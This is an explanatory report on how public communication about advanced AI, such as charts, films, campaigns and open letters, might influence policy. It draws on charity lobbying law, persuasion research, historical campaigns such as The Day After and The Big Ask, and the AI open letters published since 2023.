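# Informing the public about advanced AI: how communication work relates to policy and what it can achieve

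## What public communication about AI is, and how it is supposed to reach policy

Public communication about artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of explaining to people outside the field what AI systems can do, how they are likely to develop and what could go wrong. Journalists, researchers, charities, campaign groups, video makers and AI company staff do this work. They publish charts, articles, films, scenarios and open letters, and brief reporters and lawmakers. Much of the work concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks).

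Some of these communicators want only to help the public understand AI. Many also hope that governments will make better rules once voters or officials understand the problem. That hope rests on a theory of change, which is a stated series of steps by which an activity should produce its intended result. There are many steps between a chart or video and a working law, and people who agree about the dangers of AI often disagree about which step is least likely to work.

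### Explaining, asking and drafting

Public sense-making is the process by which people outside the field come to understand what AI can do, where it is heading and what is at stake. For example, a research group contributes to it by publishing a chart of the longest software task that AI systems could finish on their own each year, and explaining how it made the measurements and how uncertain they are. A communication organisation is one whose main product is information or explanation of this kind.

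Now a campaign group prints the same chart on a leaflet, above the words "Call your representative and ask for a yes vote on the AI Safety Bill". The leaflet is advocacy, because it asks its audience to support a position or take an action. It is also lobbying, because it tries to influence particular legislation. (A leaflet that asked people to stop using chatbots would be advocacy without being lobbying.)

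Then a lawyer uses the chart's measure to draft a clause requiring developers to notify a regulator before releasing any system that can finish tasks longer than forty hours. The lawyer argues with officials over the forty-hour threshold, who does the testing and what the penalty is. This is policy work, which means designing, drafting and negotiating rules with the people who can adopt them. It can also be lobbying if the clause is part of a bill.

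Some people define advocacy more broadly. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, political scientists who wrote a 2011 article on evaluating advocacy, count lobbying and every form of research, activist journalism and coalition-building as advocacy, according to a summary by BetterEvaluation. By that definition, the chart, the leaflet and the clause are all advocacy. The narrower definition is useful because it reflects differences that matter in law.

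### What the law lets a charity say

Federal tax law limits how much an American charity may spend on lobbying. For charities that opt for a test based on their spending, the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online code of regulations, defines lobbying in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. Direct lobbying is a communication to a legislator, a legislative employee or an official who helps to shape legislation that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is a communication to the public that meets the same two conditions and also encourages the recipient to act. Encouragement includes telling people to contact a legislator, printing the legislator's phone number or enclosing a postcard. Naming the legislators who are undecided or opposed also counts, even without any request.

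If one element is missing, the communication usually escapes. Among the worked examples in the regulation is a newsletter article that praises a pending bill and recommends its passage. It is not grassroots lobbying, because it does not push readers to do anything. Another is a pamphlet with a coupon for readers to send to their legislators, printed with "I support a drug-free America". That escapes too, since the slogan matches no particular bill. By the same reasoning, a leaflet with the AI chart and the words "call your representative about AI" would probably fall outside the definition, and adding the name of a bill would bring it inside. (Paid advertisements in the mass media face a stricter presumption in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill.)

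Another exception covers nonpartisan analysis, study or research. The analysis may even take a side on a bill, provided it contains a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own conclusion and does not go only to people interested in one side. In one set of examples in the eCFR, a newsletter story that supports a bill and names the undecided legislators counts as lobbying. The same story is not lobbying if it gives a full and fair account of the facts, but it becomes lobbying again if it also asks readers to contact those legislators.

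Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Analysis Fact Sheet* (2018) recommends the exception for nonpartisan analysis to charities as a way to do the most advocacy for the least lobbying expense. But a charity can lose this benefit later. Suppose it sends a partisan report on a bill to 50 people, then two months later mails the report to 10,000 with a letter urging them to write to their senators. Unless there is evidence that the report had another purpose, whatever the charity paid for the report itself in the previous six months then counts as a lobbying cost. Distributing the report widely without the appeal protects against this.

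Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), money that a private foundation spends trying to influence legislation is a taxable expenditure. The definitions of lobbying are largely the same, so a foundation has a reason to prefer the chart without the phone number.

Giving the draft clause to a legislative committee and recommending its adoption is ordinarily direct lobbying. But sending an agency detailed proposals for carrying out an existing law is not lobbying (the regulation's example concerns day-care licences), so some of the most consequential policy work is less legally restricted than distributing a leaflet.

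In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* separates campaigning, which includes raising awareness and changing public attitudes, from political activity, which aims to secure or oppose a change in law or in the policy or decisions of public bodies, at home or abroad. A request that ministers toughen their policy on AI is therefore political activity even if no bill exists. In the United States, the same request would be lobbying only if it concerned specific legislation.

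A charity may engage in political activity to support its charitable purposes, and may put all its resources into it for a period. Political activity may not be its continuing and sole activity, however, and it may never support a party. In an example from the Charity Commission, the regulator would refuse to register a group that exists to oppose a new runway, but would accept an environmental group that campaigns against airport policy as one part of wider work. An organisation founded solely to win a legal ban on superintelligence would presumably be refused too, while one founded to educate the public about AI could argue for the same ban. The Commission's *Charities and campaigning* (2026) reminded trustees of their responsibilities ahead of the May elections. Scotland's regulator, OSCR, has separate guidance, *Charities and campaigning on political issues guidance*.

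These rules help explain why some organisations spend many pages on why AI may be dangerous but don't say what anyone should do. Some doubt that they know the answer, while others avoid making a request because it would change their legal position or their funder's. It is hard to tell from the outside which reason applies.

The Commission also requires campaign material, however emotive, to be factually accurate and to have a legitimate evidence base. This is close to the standard for measured communication, which matches its confidence and alarm to the evidence and keeps its uncertainty visible. The two standards differ because a leaflet can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the uncertainty in its figures.

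### From exposure to enforcement

Eight links connect a message to its effect on the world. Each requires its own kind of evidence, and for each there is a substitute that is easier to get and easy to mistake for that evidence.

| Link | What has to happen | Good evidence | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People meet the message | Share of a random sample who recall it | View counts, which include repeats |
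| Understanding | They grasp its content | Accounts of it in their own words | Ratings of how clear it was |
| Belief | They change their minds | A message test, which shows different messages to randomly assigned groups, with a later follow-up | Agreement among people who agreed before |
| Salience | The issue gains importance against other issues | Unprompted answers about the country's main problems, over time | Worry in reply to a question about AI |
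| Action | They vote, call, write or organise | Records from legislators' offices, voting studies | Stated intentions |
| Political agenda | Lawmakers take the issue up | Hearings and bills, with testimony on what prompted them | A meeting with a lawmaker |
| Adopted policy | A binding rule passes | The final text, and drafts that trace its origin | A bill or a pledge |
| Enforcement | Officials make companies comply | Inspections, penalties, changed conduct | The existence of the law |

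The first half of the chain resembles one that the psychologist William McGuire drew up for persuasion in general. Designers of an American health campaign used McGuire's scheme to keep their expectations modest. As *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* explains, some of the audience drops out at each stage, so a measurable effect at the end needs very high exposure at the start. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness* warns that researchers running experiments usually put the message in front of their subjects, and so skip the step at which most people scroll past it.

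In real campaigns, the audience shrinks at each step from seeing a message to intending to act on it. *Good Arts, Good Mental Health®* (Davies, Pescud and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a four-week campaign in Western Australia that told people the arts are good for their mental health. The campaign cost just under 200,000 Australian dollars. Advertising data put its reach at between 33% and 80% of the state's population, depending on how much the platforms' audiences overlapped. In a survey afterwards, 157 of 661 people recalled the message. Of those, 77 could say correctly what it meant, 75 of the 77 agreed with it, and 54 of the 75, or about 8% of the whole sample, had some intention of acting on it.

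The same evaluation also reports a much more favorable result, with 42% of all respondents intending to act. But the interviewers had by then explained the message to everyone, so this figure reflects the survey as much as the campaign. The evaluation also measured only as far as intention, which is a weak substitute for the fifth link.

It is also risky to assume that an effect on the first step will carry through to the last. Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018), in *From awareness to behaviour*, followed a panel of adults through an Australian campaign against obesity. They found that recognising the advertisements was statistically associated, through a series of steps, with trying to exercise more or eat less fast food. Yet a separate evaluation of the campaign's first phase found that it had raised knowledge but had not changed behaviour. People who were further along on one step tended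 to be further along on the next, but this does not show that the advertisements moved them there.

A hypothetical example shows how the number of people shrinks at each step. A charity releases a video about AI in a country with 10 million adults and a parliament of 200 members. One adult in five sees it (2 million), and half of them understand it (1 million). One in ten of those who understand it change their minds (100,000), and for one in five of these, AI becomes an issue that could decide their vote (20,000). One in twenty of that group contacts a member of parliament, which makes 1,000 people, or an average of five per member.

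The remaining steps in the chain involve probabilities rather than numbers of people. Suppose the calls make parliament 5 percentage points more likely to take up a bill, one in five such bills passes, and regulators enforce half of those that pass. The video then raises the chance of an enforced law by half a percentage point (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005). It may still be worth making if the law matters enough.

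Doubling either the audience or the share of concerned people who call would double the number of calls, but the second might cost much less. Because the links multiply, improving each of the five early ones by half would yield about 7.6 times as many calls. This arithmetic leaves out a good deal. Viewers talk to one another, one of the 2 million may be a minister's adviser, and someone who already believes the message can join the chain at salience.

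### Salience, agendas and open windows

The difference between people's opinions on an issue and its salience, meaning how important it is to them compared with other issues, matters a lot for AI. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote based on rents and hospitals. Wiblin (2026) says in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want more caution, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. If so, a message that wins more agreement may add little, while one that changes nobody's opinion may still have an effect by making the issue more important to people.

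Agenda-setting is influence over which issues the public and lawmakers pay attention to. The communication scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in 1972, in a study of news coverage and voters' priorities. Lawmakers' attention is even scarcer than the public's, because a legislature has limited time for hearings and floor debate, and advocates for every cause compete for it.

Timing decides much of the competition. In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that people have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning the public mood, elections and changes of office-holder. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and it tends to close soon. A disaster can pass without leading to a law if no proposal is ready, and a good proposal can go unused for years. In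 this model, communicators work mostly on getting problems noticed and to a lesser extent on politics, while policy work supplies the proposals. Both groups have to do most of their work before anyone can see a window.

In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview with both political scientists, Teles compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, from the point of view of the person who loaded the gun. In this comparison, advocates' work has to be in place when the opportunity comes, but the result depends mostly on chance. The 5 points in the invented example could therefore be an average over twenty such videos, where nineteen achieve nothing and one, which nobody could identify beforehand, comes out in the right month and decides the outcome.

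### The counterfactual problem

The counterfactual effect of an activity is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 callers in the example would have called anyway, because a newspaper had run the same story or another group had emailed them. The video's effect is then 400 calls, though the charity can truthfully report that it received 1,000.

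It is even harder to tell whether a campaign changed policy. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns that were decided around 2010. Health care reform had decades of research behind it, years of coalition-building and tens of millions of dollars for grassroots work, and it passed. The campaign for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a united set of environmental groups and substantial business support, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt write that the difference may have been mainly luck. When a law passes, many groups will claim to be the decisive force behind it, but Teles and Schmitt think no law ever has a single decisive force.

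Communicators usually also report on their own results. The arts campaign above is a mild case. The team that ran it also wrote the evaluation, which had no comparison group, but an outside firm collected the survey answers. In the interview with Firetail, Teles complains of "vanity metrics" such as downloads and retweets, which organisations count because funders want some sign that the work is leading towards policy.

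Randomised experiments can test the early links in the chain from public communication to policy, because they provide a comparison group. The later links have no such comparison, since there is only one Congress, and the evidence consists of documents, dates and the accounts of people who were present. Teles and Schmitt conclude that judging advocacy is a craft rather than a science, and that funders should assess whole organisations over many years instead of single projects. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers a more structured approach, with a list of nine conditions that includes effective champions and favourable timing. Such a list can help funders choose what to support, but it cannot show whose work got a law passed.

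### Whom to address

With the late links so hard to measure, people who want stronger AI policy have divided over where to put their effort.

One camp thinks a lack of public demand is holding back AI policy. Wiblin, who works at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that politicians fear public opinion, and especially fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. Wiblin thinks the American government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty, since only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and a handful of factories make the hardware, but that it would have to be the country's first concern, or at least its second or third. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* describes a similar path, in which messages about everyday worries such as jobs and children make AI a more salient issue, which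 then leads to what it calls "policy demand". Its survey of 1,063 people tests the messages at the start of that path, but the later steps are argued for rather than tested.

In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis (2025) argues for taking the case about AI to the public, because persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all the first time they hear about it. Most of the public has not heard the case. Researchers, officials and heavy users of social media have heard it and made up their minds, so more papers and briefings would do little to persuade them. Ruthenis also worries that small early protests could make "crazy fringe protestors" people's first encounter with the idea. A reader replied under the essay that machine-learning researchers revise their views all the time. If that is right, the argument for ruling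 them out as an audience fails.

The other camp holds that a small number of officials and executives will make the decisions, so mass communication is aimed at the wrong people. A briefing for a committee chair starts at the sixth link and avoids all the losses before it. The chair can ask questions and the briefer can bring a worked-out proposal, whereas public alarm reaches a legislature as an unspecific demand for action. Another worry is that a mass campaign simplifies its subject and may make it partisan, which would leave carefully designed policies with less support. Public agreement may also not be enough. Even PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the strategy of a group that campaigns for a global halt to frontier development, lists race dynamics between companies and between countries as the first obstacle and does not list lack of public support.

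*Which audience is most neglected in AI safety communications* finds reasons to address both officials and the public. Officials are few and each has great influence. Briefings work for those who can get access, but many organisations already compete for it. The public gets the least attention for its size, and message tests show that its attitudes change. Political scientists disagree about whether such changes affect policy, as the essay notes, and nobody has measured this for AI. Staff at the AI companies already know the arguments, and commercial incentives keep them from changing course.

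That observation about company staff suggests that the two camps really disagree about why decision-makers do not act. If officials have not heard the case, explaining it to a few hundred of them is far easier than explaining it to a nation. But another briefing will change little if they have heard it and acting would mean losing donors, growth or a lead over China. Voters who care about the issue are then one of the few things that could change officials' incentives. Both kinds of official probably exist, but nobody knows in what proportions.

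American precedents do not favour addressing only the general public or only specialists. The campaign for cap and trade communicated with the public on a much larger scale than AI campaigners can manage, and it failed. Teles and Schmitt also describe the opposite case, a proposal for standards for comparing how well medical treatments work. Its supporters spent decades winning over the medical profession but built no grassroots support. When the proposal came before the public, opponents successfully mischaracterised it as "death panels".

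## What studies of earlier news, films and campaigns found

Political scientists and psychologists measured the effects of mass communication long before AI became a public issue. No single study tracks a message from the time people see or hear it to the enforcement of a resulting policy.

### A randomised experiment on the news

It is usually hard to tell whether news coverage makes people talk about an issue or whether editors cover what people are already talking about. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading American news outlets to run certain stories at times chosen by coin toss. They recruited 48 outlets, of which 33 took part in the main experiment, among them The Nation, Ms. Magazine and High Country News. Most were small, with a median of 50,000 subscribers according to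 *Harvard Experiment Finds Large Effects From Small News Outlets* (Alcorn, 2017).

For each run, the researchers picked one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. Two to five outlets volunteered, agreed on a narrower subject and each wrote roughly one article on it. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news in that area, such as a presidential speech on immigration. A coin flip decided which week the outlets published their articles in, usually on a Tuesday. In the other week they carried on as normal. The team did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, and compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

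On the first day, posts in the policy area rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts. The effect then shrank and had nearly vanished by the sixth day. Over the week it added 13,166 posts, or 10.4% of a normal week's volume. The figure most people quote, 62.7%, compares the week's extra posts with a single day's normal volume. The number of separate authors rose by 23.9% on the first day. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions.

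This is a lot of posts for about three extra articles in small magazines, but the exact number is uncertain. The team stopped collecting data once the effect was statistically significant, and says a rough confidence interval would therefore run from about zero to about twice the estimate. Only about 570 of the extra posts were about the specific subject of the articles. The researchers infer that many people wrote about the wider policy area instead, but they did not trace how this happened. They also kept the individual stories secret to protect the outlets. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directed a public policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told the New York Times that this left questions about how generally the result applies. Alcorn also asks whether Twitter is a fair proxy for national conversation.

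The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took. Both supporters and opponents posted more, but the supporters' posts increased by more, so the shift could have happened without anyone changing their mind.

The experiment gives no evidence about policy, because the researchers did not measure what any legislator did and each run was over in a week. Posting about an issue is a sign of attention, so the result shows a brief effect at roughly the fourth link of the chain, salience. The effect was about a hundredth the size of the Twitter reaction to a new episode of the television drama *Scandal*.

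*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on how news affects beliefs, with about 15,000 readers of Focus Online, a large German news site. Volunteers browsed a copy of the homepage containing either a true or a false story that the researchers had added. In the first experiment, the true story reported that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and the false one that it had risen. Afterwards, 68.5% of those who saw the true story knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. But the two groups did not differ measurably in how safe they felt walking after dark or in their support for facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap showed the same pattern.

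The 33-point gap overstates how much people learn from a true story, because the comparison group read a false story rather than no story. The study detected no effect on policy views, but its design made one hard to produce. People read one short news item and straight afterwards answered questions about policies only loosely connected to the fact. Still, the result suggests that correcting a factual belief does not automatically change what people want the government to do.

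### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the area around Kansas City. About 100 million people watched. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, while conservative commentators warned of public hysteria. Overpeck (2012) recounts in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* that both sides expected the film to affect its audience.

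On the evening ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after it aired. Adams, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, report that the film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war. They also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no new mass movement. The only unexpected result was a rally of support for President Reagan, whose nuclear policies the freeze campaigners opposed.

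There may have been few people left to persuade. By 1982, as many as eight in ten Americans already told pollsters they supported a nuclear freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. A University of Chicago master's thesis by Powell finds that the public's sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was falling by the time the film appeared.

A second survey asked different questions and found larger effects. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found a substantial effect on the salience of nuclear war. People also felt less able to prevent one, and rated survival as less likely and less desirable. Yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activity, especially those who had seen the film.

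Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it, which is plausible, but a before-and-after survey has trouble separating the film's effects from those of other frightening news that week. West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of American missiles on 22 November, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks the next day.

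The most famous claim about *The Day After* is about its effect on Reagan. He watched a tape at Camp David on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). Craig (2023, *The Day After*) connects the film with a reversal in Reagan's policy that made the world safer. JoBlo's *Did 1983’s The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* quotes the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, as saying that it sent Reagan into such a tailspin that he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In August 2026, an opinion piece in Jewish World Review repeated the claim that the film had shifted Reagan's views on whether nuclear war was winnable.

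The evidence for this is weak. In the same diary entry, Reagan concluded that America should do "all we can to have a deterrent", which was already his policy. He had said in a radio address in April 1982, eighteen months before he saw the film, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. After seeing it, he sped up research on missile defence and went ahead with the new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. The treaty came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader. Meyer said in 2010 that the story of Reagan sending him a telegram crediting the film was a myth.

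Historians still disagree about why the treaty happened. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner disputes the usual explanation that the American military build-up forced the Soviets to negotiate. He points out that former Soviet leaders denied it, and gives much more credit to years of mass protest. The film may have been a small part of that pressure, and it clearly upset a president who already feared nuclear war. But nobody has identified a decision he would have made differently without it.

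### The Big Ask

*The Day After* reached a huge audience without calling on viewers to do anything in particular. The environmental group Friends of the Earth reached far fewer people with The Big Ask, a campaign it launched in Britain in May 2005 for a law that would oblige the government to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3% a year. Supporters asked their members of parliament (MPs) to sign an early day motion, a formal statement MPs can use to show support for something. Close to 200,000 people contacted their MPs about it, and 412 of the 646 MPs signed.

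David Cameron, leader of the opposition Conservatives since December 2005, backed the call for a bill in September 2006. The Labour government announced one that November. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008, after a final House of Commons vote in which only three MPs opposed it.

The campaign came before the law, and the law resembled what the campaigners had asked for. In *Friends of the Earth as a policy entrepreneur* (2018), Neil Carter and Mike Childs use Kingdon's idea of separate streams to argue that the group had a real influence. The campaigners had a proposal ready and had built support for it in every party by the time the politics became favourable. Childs worked for Friends of the Earth, so this is partly an organisation's account of its own success. But the signatures and dates are public, and Bryony Worthington, a former campaigner for the group, later helped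 draft the bill inside government.

Several other developments also made a climate law more likely. Cameron was using the environment to change his party's image, and Labour did not want to be outdone. David Miliband, who became environment secretary in May 2006, wanted a bill. The Stern Review, a report for the Treasury on the economics of climate change, came out two weeks before the government's announcement. Britain might have passed some sort of climate law anyway, but it seems less likely that it would have passed this one, so early and with so little opposition.

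The final text differs from the original request by setting limits on emissions over five-year periods instead of annual cuts, and by creating an independent Committee on Climate Change to advise on the limits. Those details came from ordinary policy work, in which officials and ministers had to decide which commitments a government could be held to.

### How often campaigns change minds

The largest body of experiments on political persuasion comes from elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone. The contacts included letters, phone calls, advertisements and home visits. On average, they had about zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Kalla and Broockman then ran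 nine experiments of their own, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact, and again found an average effect of about zero.

They found two kinds of exception. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had put a lot of work into finding out which voters might care. Researchers also sometimes found an effect from contact long before election day if they measured it immediately, but it faded before the vote. Someone who measures a message's effect on the day people see it could easily mistake a short-lived effect for lasting persuasion.

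Voters' minds are especially hard to change in general elections. Voters know the candidates' parties and hear from both sides, so one more leaflet adds little. The same analysis found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't rely on a party label. Changes of opinion on other subjects can sometimes last longer. In a Miami experiment that the same two researchers published in 2016, a two-way conversation of about ten minutes with a trained canvasser at the door reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Repeating such conversations with millions of people would be expensive.

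### Whose preferences American policy follows

A campaign that changes public opinion may still not change policy, and the best-known American study of how opinion affects policy is discouraging. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked people whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change. They then checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

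Taken alone, the views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. But when Gilens and Page put middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups into one statistical model, the middle-income coefficient fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. Ordinary people often got what they wanted, but apparently because richer people wanted it as well. Policy was also hard to change. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

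The main objection is that the two income groups agree so often, with a correlation of 0.78 between their preferences, that it is hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulations to argue that the method tends to greatly underestimate the influence of the middle. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reexamined the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

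Peter Enns made a related criticism, and Gilens replied that agreement of this kind is only "democracy by coincidence", which gives ordinary people no protection when the affluent want something else. That seems right as a point about democracy, but the agreement still matters a great deal for predicting whether a campaign can work. If rich and middle-income voters both want a law, its chances may not depend much on whose wishes count, and opposition from organised interests becomes the more serious obstacle.

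Gilens and Page can't fully show whether the result holds for issues that people care about intensely. Their issues were all prominent enough for a national pollster to ask about, but most were never among the public's top concerns. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, looked at 39 policies across the American states and found that policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues, but only about half the time overall. Pepper Culpepper's 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* similarly argues that business tends to win when few voters are paying attention and loses some of its advantage when many are.

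Public attention to an issue helps, but it does not guarantee that a policy will pass. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales, and the issue dominated the news. A bill to require them got 54 votes in the Senate in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed.

### The issue-attention cycle

Public attention also fades, in a pattern the economist Anthony Downs described in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first only experts and activists worry about a problem. Then some event brings it to everyone's notice, and the public demands a solution. After a while people see what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. The original problem then gets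 little attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up when attention was highest keep working.

Barasi (2019), in *Polls reveal surge in concern in UK about climate change*, reports that the share of British people who named the environment as one of the country's top three issues rose from 9% in late 2017 to 17% in early 2019. Over eleven days in April 2019, Extinction Rebellion held street protests, the BBC aired a documentary by David Attenborough, and the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg visited the country. By the end of the month, the figure was 24%. About half the total rise therefore came before those events. Because the events happened at the same time, the polls can't show how much each contributed.

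The previous wave of public attention had produced institutions that could act on this one. In May 2019 the Committee on Climate Change, which the 2008 Act had created, advised the government to aim for net zero emissions by 2050. Parliament wrote the target into the Act in June. Without the committee and the Act, ministers would have needed a new law and probably much more time, and public attention might have faded before they finished.

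In *Did the 2026 heatwaves move public opinion?*, Akehurst (2026) reports that attention to climate fell sharply around the start of the war in Ukraine, while many of the targets and policies stayed in place. This matches the end of Downs's cycle, when attention fades but policies remain, better than the middle, when the public gradually realises what those policies would cost. The war and the rising cost of living seem to have reduced attention to climate at least as much as any such realisation did.

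In the summer of 2026, long heatwaves and wildfires brought back some of the attention to climate change. The share of voters who picked climate as a top concern doubled or nearly doubled in Britain, France and Spain. In Britain it was still below its 2019 to 2021 level, and the cost of living remained the leading concern. Hot spells in the previous two summers had barely affected the polls, and YouGov found no change in June 2026 either. Akehurst, who commissioned some of the polling, thinks concern rose this time because the extreme weather lasted longer and got sustained coverage. Akehurst also thinks the coverage was sustained partly because there was less other news.

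Downs didn't specify how long each stage should last or when an issue might return, so almost any rise and fall in attention would seem to confirm his model. Its most useful idea is the last one, that attention is temporary but institutions persist. If that is right, the value of a surge in attention depends on what governments set up before it ends.

### Base rates for a new campaign

These studies suggest that a few well-timed articles can get more people talking about a new issue within a day, but the effect will probably be gone within a week unless further events or coverage renew it. On a subject where people have already taken sides, a single message will probably change about zero minds on average. AI is a newer subject than nuclear weapons or party politics and fewer people have settled views on it, so the better comparison may be a ballot measure, where persuasion is more common.

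The chance of getting a law is much harder to estimate, because researchers tend to write about campaigns that preceded something important and nobody has a full list of the ones that failed. The Big Ask, which succeeded, had a drafted proposal, rival parties that each stood to gain from it, and sympathetic people in government. The background checks bill had far more public support, but too few senators backed it. Communicators can help bring about some of these conditions but are unlikely to control all of them.

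## Open letters and short expert statements since 2023

The Big Ask relied on many people making one specific demand of their MPs, whereas the best-known public statements about the dangers of AI have depended much more on who signed them. Since 2023, two American non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, have published four such statements, which differ greatly in how much they ask for.

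### From a pause to a declaration

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also called for lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

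By 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. Two days after that report, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that the letter had leaked early, that some people had maliciously added false names, and that not all the real signatories fully agreed with the letter. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, in July.

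The second text is a single 22-word sentence, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) reports more than 350 signatories, far fewer than the pause letter had. But the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no request for a law, a pause or a budget.

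The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories. The statement's own site showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, while a list on the institute's main site gives 134,015.

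The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. (The release is dated after the launch.) The 95% seems to be everyone except the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation, so it probably includes people who were unsure or wanted something else. The 64% is a better measure of support for the statement.

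The fourth and longest text is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A group that met in New Orleans in January 2026 drafted it, and the coalition behind it announced it on 4 March. One of its 33 principles, which are grouped under five headings, repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence, but many concern products already on sale. For example, companies would have to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts before release, and executives could face criminal penalties over some systems aimed at children. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a coalition of conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups. According to the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 908 people and 313 organisations have signed. Visitors to the site can also join the mailing list of a companion campaign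 for regulation.

All four texts are advocacy in the sense of asking for support, though the one-sentence statement barely qualifies. None mentions a bill, so they probably don't count as lobbying under US tax law.

### What a list of names can show

The Center for AI Safety explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI. It wanted its *Statement on AI Risk* to make this easier by creating "common knowledge" that many experts share the concern. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The Future of Life Institute gave much the same reason for its own statement in 2025.

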